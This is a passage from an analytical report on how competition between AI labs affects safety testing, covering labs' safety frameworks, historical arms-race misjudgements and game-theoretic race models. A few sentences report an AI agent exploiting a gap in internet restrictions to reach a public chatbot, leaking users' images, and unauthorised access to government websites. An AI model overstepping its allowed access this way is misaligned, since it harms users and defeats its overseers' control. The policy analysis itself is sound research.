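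Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to labs giving access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, which makes it hard to insist on another month of testing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a long test before release would come too late, since a misaligned model can do harm during training. If Hobbhahn is right, the length of testing before release measures only part of the time a lab spends on safety, and perhaps not the most important part.

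None of these reports isolates the effect of a close rival. An o3 tester told the *Financial Times* that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customers can create that demand even if no rival is close. In 2026 testers blamed the speed of development and the price of computing power. Competition probably contributes to both, but a lab with no rivals might also shorten tests to earn money sooner.

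### What labs' own safety rules say about rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and in each one, what the company requires of itself can depend on what other developers do.

| Company | Condition | What the company may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | It must announce the change and stay more protective |
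| Anthropic | It stops believing that it has a significant lead | End a delay that it promised to make while ahead | It says it would still strongly consider pausing |
| Google | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | Treat its own release as adding little risk | This is one consideration among several, and applies to misuse |

OpenAI puts this most plainly in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025: if a rival makes such a release, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that OpenAI published the clause shortly after the reports of shorter testing. Swan describes the clause as allowing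 OpenAI to consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a rival has released a similar one, but the published conditions are stricter than that.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the framework's critical level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards.

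Anthropic's clause depends more on what the company believes about its rivals. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doing AI research has dramatically sped up progress. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

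Anthropic's second promise is that if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no such promise for when a rival is close and careless, which is the case that the argument for hurrying is about. Anthropic also has no duty to delay under the first promise if it cannot tell how close its rivals are, because that promise requires clear evidence. This may be the usual situation, since the leading labs are probably only months apart.

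In the first version of its safety rules, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is rare direct evidence that competition led a lab to loosen a safety rule, because someone inside the lab gave competitors as a reason. However, the pledge was about future conduct, and a lab can weaken such a pledge without shortening any particular test.

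When Google decides whether to release a model that criminals could misuse, it considers which other models they could use instead. If those are as capable and have few protections, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". That makes sense for misuse, since someone who can already get dangerous help from one model gains little from another. The reasoning would fail for a model that pursues harmful goals of its own, because one lab's misaligned model doesn't make another's any less dangerous. Google does not list rivals' models among its considerations when it judges safeguards against that risk.

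In both cases, Google compares its security with that of other companies, and may accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches or exceeds what they apply to similar models. If every lab used this test, they could all match one another at a level too low to stop a capable thief.

Outsiders can check whether the conditions in OpenAI's and Google's clauses hold, because those clauses refer to models that a rival has already released, but they can't check Anthropic's condition, which depends on what the company believes about its lead.

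### Labs that slowed down anyway

Labs have also accepted delays while competitors were active. Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was and unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences.

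On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair their systems. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to hacking tools. Such a warning might spur a rival by revealing a lab's progress, but Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether this one changed OpenAI's release schedule.

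OpenAI called another halt after the one that followed the Hugging Face break-in. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that in September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause followed several incidents. In one, an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks without any such accident.

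In September 2026, OpenAI began a large project on the day it heard a rumour, and in the same month it stopped its most important training for safety reasons. Whether a lab hurries evidently depends on more than how close it thinks its rivals are. In OpenAI's case, an accident that had already happened mattered more than the competition, at least for a while.

These cases can't show how much a close rival usually shortens safety work. Labs have good reason to publicise their pauses, and unhappy employees have reason to tell journalists about rushed tests, so both kinds of case reach the public more often than ordinary decisions do. Nobody can observe the schedule a lab would have followed without its rival, either. Anthropic delayed Claude before ChatGPT had shown how large the market was, so the delay may have seemed a smaller commercial sacrifice then than it does now. Restricting Mythos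 Preview may have both reduced risk and won publicity. To measure the effect of rivalry, a researcher would need internal schedules from before and after each piece of news about a competitor, and no lab has published those.

### A race game with people and language models

An experiment can provide the comparison missing from public records, because the experimenter sets the rules and sees every choice. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had language models play a race game and compared them with 341 people who had played it in an earlier study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. The people and the models never played each other.

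Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round, without seeing the other's choice for that round. Safe moves a company forward by 1.0 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and the two share it if they tie.

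The winner then faces a risk of losing everything, prize and points included:

q = p × (number of Unsafe rounds / total rounds)

Domingos and Han set the maximum risk, p, at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups of players. The loser keeps its points and does not face this risk.

In the payoff table in the first part of the report, each company makes one choice and keeps to it for nine rounds. If companies can choose again each round, a single Unsafe round is tempting even at the highest risk, because it turns a tie into a win against a rival that always plays Safe. With p at 90% over nine rounds, one Unsafe round carries a 10% risk, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × (10.4 + 100), or about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

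If the other company responds with one Unsafe round of its own, the two tie again and each carries some risk. The expected payoffs for the company that moved first are then about 59.3 points when p is 10%, 56 when it is 60% and 54 when it is 90%. At the two higher levels, it would have done better to stay Safe. Safe play can therefore last in this game if each company expects the other to respond, which requires each to see what the other has done.

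A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population predicts that players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the low risk, 98% at the medium risk and 2% at the high risk. People did not follow this pattern. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% risk groups, the comparison they had planned in advance. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

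People in this game seem to have reacted more to the race than to the size of the danger. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they were behind. In Pham and colleagues' statistical model for predicting Unsafe choices, the opponent's previous action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight. If lab leaders react the same way, misjudging a rival's position would distort their decisions even when they know the risks of their own system well.

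The language models varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its sequences of choices did not closely match people's. People's games fell into eleven common patterns, and most models used only a few of these. The best predictor of a model's choices also varied. It was the opponent's past choices for Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the assigned risk for two of the Gemini models.

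In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, roughly as the human results would suggest. When the prompt instead described the company's executive as someone who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

Some of this behaviour may come from models misunderstanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the correct figures for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. The results for models are therefore weak evidence of how a person running a lab would choose, or even of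 how the same model would choose if the game were worded differently.

The human results also have limits. The experiment did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind, so a player who was behind may have differed from the leader in other ways. More importantly, both players knew exactly how far apart they were, while Lab A has to guess. The game therefore leaves out the two steps, signal and estimate, at which OpenAI went wrong in September.

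### Two rivals that were further behind than feared

Governments have made the same kind of error on a much larger scale, and historians now know what the rivals were really doing.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Those were reasonable signs of a German bomb effort, and Germany did start a uranium project. But in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project stayed small and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The United States went on to employ more than 100,000 people on its own bomb. In August 1943, the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller still warned that Germany might have material for several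 weapons by the end of the year.

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos learned from papers a German physicist had left in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The Americans did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, but hardly anyone followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder to save time than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Fear of a German bomb had started the programme, but by then it continued because the war with Japan was still being fought and the bomb was nearly ready.

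The Germans had made the opposite mistake of assuming that they were ahead. Britain held ten of their leading scientists at a country house, Farm Hall, and secretly recorded them as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Because of that assumption, several at first refused to believe it.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of producing such missiles in large numbers. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Analysts had good evidence that the rocket worked but very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. A lab would also be going beyond its evidence if it inferred from one impressive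 result that its rival can produce a series of better models.

In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true figure was about four. Kennedy's government announced in October that the United States was far ahead, but it kept expanding its forces and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now publicly exposed as weaker, tried to place missiles in Cuba the next year. It then built up its long-range missile force, and by the end of the decade it had about as many of these missiles as the United States.

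Robert McNamara oversaw the American expansion as defence secretary. In a speech in September 1967, he said that the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union planned to build.

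## How the gap between rivals changes the safety they choose

McNamara's remark suggests that a race is safer when each side knows more about the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its model of a race to build the first powerful AI also gives an exact relation between a team's lead and the safety it chooses.

### Capability, safety and enmity

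In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ (the Greek letter mu). Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the other teams' systems don't affect the outcome. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

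A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is for a rival to succeed first. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A lab that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1.

The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 0.2, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions, unless the strongest has cut its own safety to 0.2 or less. If μ is 5, the more skilled team usually wins.

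To convert these units to months, suppose complete safety takes twelve months of work and each month adds a twelfth. Lab A's six-month lead is then 0.5.

### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose first that both labs know each other's capability. Lab A leads by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. If Lab B lets Lab A win, it expects a payoff of (1 − e)s. To overtake, Lab B has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

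s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

Lab A can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving Lab B a reason to overtake. If it chose less, it would add risk for no benefit, and if it chose more, it would lose. Its safety is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

When e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance. When e = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 means a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

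At the sixfold yearly rate of progress, if a rival finds Lab A's algorithm and that algorithm doubles efficiency, Lab A's lead might fall from 10.6 months to six, or from six to 1.4.

| Lab A's lead | Disaster risk, e = 1 | Disaster risk, e = 0.5 | Disaster risk, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 months | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4 months | 88% | 77% | 0% |

At e = 1, Lab A does six months of safety work when it leads by six months, the same point at which the two labs stopped undercutting each other in the earlier example. But if both labs think a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, Lab A can finish all twelve months with a lead of only 1.4 months. In this model, a close rival is dangerous only if the labs also care a great deal about which of them wins.

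The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses Lab B's enmity because Lab B decides whether to overtake. So Lab A may be under pressure to hurry even if it would not much mind losing to Lab B, as long as it still wants to win.

Lab A, which has the higher capability, wins whether both labs cut safety or both take every precaution. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, Lab A's expected payoff is 0.6 and Lab B's is 0.3, compared with 1 and 0.5 under complete safety. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement, although neither can safely act alone. At an enmity of 1, Lab B gets nothing in either case, so it has no reason to agree.

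### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case, which they call public information, with two others. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own.

With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

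When each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams with e = 1, safety is half of capability. A weak team takes few precautions because it expects to lose otherwise.

For two teams, and as long as μ is low enough that no team reaches complete safety, the chance of disaster is

- 1 − μ/(2e) with no information
- 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) with private information
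- 1 − μ/(3e) with public information

For higher values of μ the last two formulas have extra terms, which the table includes.

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams don't know their own strength. Such a team can't tell whether it needs to cut corners, and it has an even chance of winning if it doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. This is a poor description of today's frontier labs, since they can measure their own models.

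Neither private nor public information is always safer. Under public information, the danger comes from two teams being close in skill, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/μ, where μ is how much skill matters. Under private information, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which requires every team to be weak. For two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ², so private information is safer when μ is high. Public information is safer when μ is low and enmity is lower.

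More teams make the race more dangerous under both public information and no information. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83% under public information. Under private information, extra teams can lower the risk if μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

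### How decisive a small lead is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. They write about two states building a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

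e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure chance, and as m grows without limit the formula approaches Armstrong and colleagues' rule.

Suppose two labs are level and one drops a tenth of its precautions. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if decisiveness, m, is 1, to 65% if m is 6, and to 88% if m is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety improves a lab's chance of winning very little, so both labs take more precautions.

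Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, because the follower sees that cutting safety won't win the race, while rivals that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

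Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is decisive and skill matters enough. When m falls, two labs that know they are level quickly raise their safety, because each sees that a small cut in safety no longer gives it much of an advantage. Under private information, a weak lab never learns whether its rival is just ahead or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks. The lower the enmity, the more skill has to matter for public information to be more dangerous. When performance alone decides the race, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the dividing line at a μ of about 1.44 if enmity is 0.9, 1.7 if it is 0.5 and 4.1 if it is 0.1. The main example is almost exactly on this line, with a risk of about 49% for both kinds of information.

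Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If the next advance comes from running known methods on more chips, a lab with slightly more chips would probably win, and news that two labs are level would be dangerous. If the advance depends on an undiscovered algorithm, luck matters more and the same news does less harm. A lab that has just been surprised by its own discovery has some evidence for the second case, and so some reason to doubt premise 5, that less safety work would put it first.

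Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans then gave speed even more priority over safety.

They illustrate the effects of information with four more cases.

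| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The long-range missile race: high risk |
| Public information | The space race: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race fits the model's account of a state that wrongly believes it is behind. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without starting a race. But its neighbours had no comparable programmes, so it may have had nobody to race even if the secret had come out. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and four examples can't test it.

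### Safety warnings that reveal progress

Both models treat what rivals know as fixed, but in practice labs choose what to reveal. A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI model has a good reason to disclose it, since defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Ding models the drawback, which is that rivals can infer from the warning that the lab is probably advanced, because dangerous abilities appear more often in advanced AI models.

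In Ding's model, Lab A has proof of a hazard and either warns the public or stays silent. Lab A knows whether its research is advanced, but Lab B doesn't. A warning lets defenders lower the chance of an accident that would hurt both labs. Lab B then decides whether to make its next investment, such as a training run, earlier than planned. Investing earlier raises the chance of that accident.

Hurrying is worth v_H to Lab B if Lab A is advanced and v_L if it is not. It costs c, which here means the ordinary cost of hurrying, not capability. It also carries an extra expected cost h, because the warning has confirmed that the hazard is real. Lab B therefore gains from hurrying only if the probability that Lab A is advanced is greater than

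u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Let q be the share of labs holding such proof that are advanced. Lab B hurries after at least some warnings if q > u, and after none if q is u or lower. A warning confirms a danger, but the hazard is also evidence of a lead worth chasing. Lab B hurries only if that evidence is strong enough to outweigh the danger. In Ding's numerical example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. If q is 0.7, Lab B hurries after at least some warnings.

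Advanced labs lose more than others when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If Lab B hurried after every warning, so many advanced labs might stay silent that a warning would no longer be good evidence of a lead, and hurrying would stop being worthwhile. When the reward for warning is modest, Lab B therefore hurries after only some warnings in equilibrium.

Governments could pay labs to report hazards. The table shows what happens in Ding's example when a larger subsidy raises a lab's total return on warning from 4 to 7 in the model's units.

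| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs with proof that warn | 18% | 33% |
| Other labs with proof that warn | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a lab that warns is advanced | 60% | 61% |
| Chance that Lab B hurries after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The subsidy brings more warnings, but Lab B also responds to a larger share of them by hurrying. At a return of 7, the warnings do more harm than good. An official who checked only the published warnings would miss this harm, because they would be as accurate as before and come from almost the same mix of labs. A small subsidy helps in this example. With the best one, accident risk falls by 0.039 points, compared with 0.020 points with no subsidy.

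Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if preventing it is the lab's only reason to warn. Such a lab would not issue a warning if it expected pursuit to add more risk than the defenders removed. The proof doesn't cover a warning that also wins the lab customers, because the publicity gives the lab another reason to warn.

A confidential channel to defenders works much better than a larger subsidy. When Ding adds such a channel to the example with a return of 4, the chance that Lab B hurries after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it did without the channel. This happens even though confidential reports help defenders somewhat less than public ones.

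These figures are invented for illustration. The model also assumes that Lab B can still catch up. If Lab A's lead were too large for that, news of its progress would discourage Lab B from hurrying. Real announcements also often include test scores, as Anthropic's did for Mythos Preview, so a rival may not need to infer anything from the warning itself.

### Losers that can also cause a disaster

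Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. This assumption suits a race in which the winner takes control of everything at once, but it fits badly if several labs have similar systems within months of each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions. They give the winner's safety a weight of γ (gamma), between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ.

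The race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because each side bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. For two teams with no information, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, in a race that performance alone decides, the chance of disaster is 25% if only the winner's precautions matter. If both teams' precautions matter equally, the formula gives 62.5%. Losers also tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions under private information when enmity is high.

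If Lab B's system remains dangerous after Lab A has won, Lab A's victory removes less of the risk than it would under premise 4, which weakens the case for hurrying. The original model can't represent this effect.

### Races with more than one move

Teams in both models choose their safety only once, whereas real labs can wait, watch and change course. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies a race over many periods, in which the follower may catch up and either side can wait until it understands the technology better. With moderate enmity or a weak follower, the follower holds back unless it draws level, so a close race is more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky system while it is behind. If it catches up, it can compete with a safer version and becomes more careful, so a narrower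 gap lowers the risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people who fell behind also took more risks. The formula Δ/e is therefore a better guide to a leader's choices than to total risk in a long race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that partial improvements in safety can backfire. If a system goes from very risky to fairly risky, a state that would have held it back may use it, and its rival may follow. A safety method that Lab A shares with Lab B could have the same effect, unless it removes enough of the danger.

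*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Near parity, both tend to race unless they think a catastrophe would be very harmful. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the follower races, because the leader expects to win even if it is careful. A lab with only these two options may therefore switch suddenly from pausing to racing after news of a rival, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' formula would predict a gradual cut in safety.

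Similar algorithms may directly increase the pressure to release early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release systems too early when their technologies are more closely correlated. It also finds an opposing effect, because a firm may delay its own release to learn from a rival's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that labs' ability to restrain each other by watching and responding depends partly on how long they hide their internal models.

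### Whether safety always costs speed

In both models each unit of safety costs one unit of speed, up to complete safety. Early safety work probably achieves more than later work, because testers find the most obvious faults first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a curve of this kind, in which safety after t months is

1 − e^(−λt)

Here e is again 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which a lab learns to make its system safe. If λ is 0.25 a month, twelve months of work leaves a 5% chance of disaster and six months leaves 22%. With an enmity of 1, a rival six months behind still leads Lab A to cut its safety work to six months, but the chance of disaster is then 22%, compared with 50% in the straight-line version. A very small lead is worse by comparison, since the risk at 1.4 months is 70%.

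Some safety measures reduce performance only slightly. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it reasons. The method cut unsafe answers from one small model by about 41% and lowered its average accuracy on general tests by 1.8 percentage points, though another model lost considerably more accuracy. This is weak evidence about a race, because the experiment used small models and measured accuracy rather than delay. But if Lab A has measures like this one, having a close rival is not a good reason to drop them.

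In the models, a team also knows how much its precautions reduce the risk. A real lab can't know whether six months of safety work leaves a 22% risk or a 50% one. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cautious state would invest less in safety if it were unsure of the effect, which would make the race more dangerous.

### Capabilities that labs can only estimate

Frontier labs fall somewhere between private and public information, because they can see only each other's released models.

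A biased estimate of its lead affects how much safety work a lab does. In the earlier example, Lab A was six months ahead of four rivals but planned as if its lead were 3.9 months, because it reacted to whichever rival looked closest. If Lab A treated that estimate as fact and e was 1, it would cut its safety work from six months to 3.9. Under the straight-line version of the model, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 68%, even though no rival had moved closer.

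## When a shared risk of catastrophe makes rivals slow down

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, frontier labs can respond to each other, and a bad enough disaster at one would ruin the others too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause as well. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" of that kind. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and work out when two rivals would stop without an agreement.

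### When each lab can see the other stop

In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each can stop permanently. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can occur at hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate stays level or rises as the leading technology advances, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so if both firms stop before a disaster, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

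Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Suppose the two are level, and let G be the rate at which one firm's profit would grow if it carried on while its rival stood still. Carrying on adds to all of the firm's future income at the rate G and puts all of it at risk at the rate λ. Stopping is therefore better when

G ≤ λ

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race never goes past the first point at which this holds. At that point, if its rival stopped, a firm would rather stop too than continue alone. The rival knows this, so it knows that stopping will end the race, and it prefers that to continuing. The race also goes at least as far as a firm with no serious competitor would take it.

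A race with a definite end can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, while the revenue the firms compete for grows at a rate of 0.3. If the firms split the market evenly regardless of who is ahead, they stop after about 1.0 unit of time, and the formulas give a 22% chance of disaster by then. If market share also depends on who is ahead, G can rise from 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.8, the firms race for about 3.5 units, with a 78% chance of disaster.

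### Slow detection and low trust

A lab usually can't see whether a rival has stopped its research. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study a race in which news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping alone is worse than racing, and the firms may race until a disaster happens. In an example with a constant hazard, this can happen if news arrives at a rate below

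rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the discount rate, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit. With r at 0.1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and λ at 1, the limit is 1/15, so the average detection delay would have to be longer than 15 units of time, although a disaster takes only one unit to arrive on average. Detection has to be this slow because the firms get about 8.5 times as much if both stop at once as they do if both race to the end.

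With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends the race, but each firm still prefers to stop second. So the firms may keep racing for a while past the point where both should have stopped. The average overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay in news.

Doubt about the rival's willingness to stop does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, however great the danger. The table uses the same numbers, with an average delay of two units before news of a stop arrives.

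| Trust | Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 9% | Both firms race until a disaster, in every equilibrium |
| Medium | 9 to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until a disaster, depending on what each expects |
| High | Above 17% | Rational firms may still stop at once, and the chance that two of them race for ever has an upper limit |

The limit in the last row falls quickly as each firm becomes more confident that its rival is rational. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

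These thresholds are low because the disaster in the example is so close. Firms facing a smaller hazard need to be more confident that their rival is rational before they stop. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that no equilibrium ends the race unless there is at least a 38% chance that the rival is rational.

Faster detection can also make things worse. A firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to notice and follow sooner, but a firm also loses less by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Rational firms can both stop at once if news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race in every equilibrium, and below 0.6 units a firm does better by stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be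 harmful when rivals barely trust each other.

All this assumes that the danger ends when development does. A finished system may stay dangerous, and then a firm faces the existing hazard whether it stops or not. The condition for stopping becomes

G ≤ λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising. A severe but constant danger then gives no reason to stop. A higher level of danger even prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

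### Labs that can slow down and speed up again

A lab that pauses training can start again the next day. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let each firm choose any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below one. Danger arises only when the leading system gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, so the firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than g.

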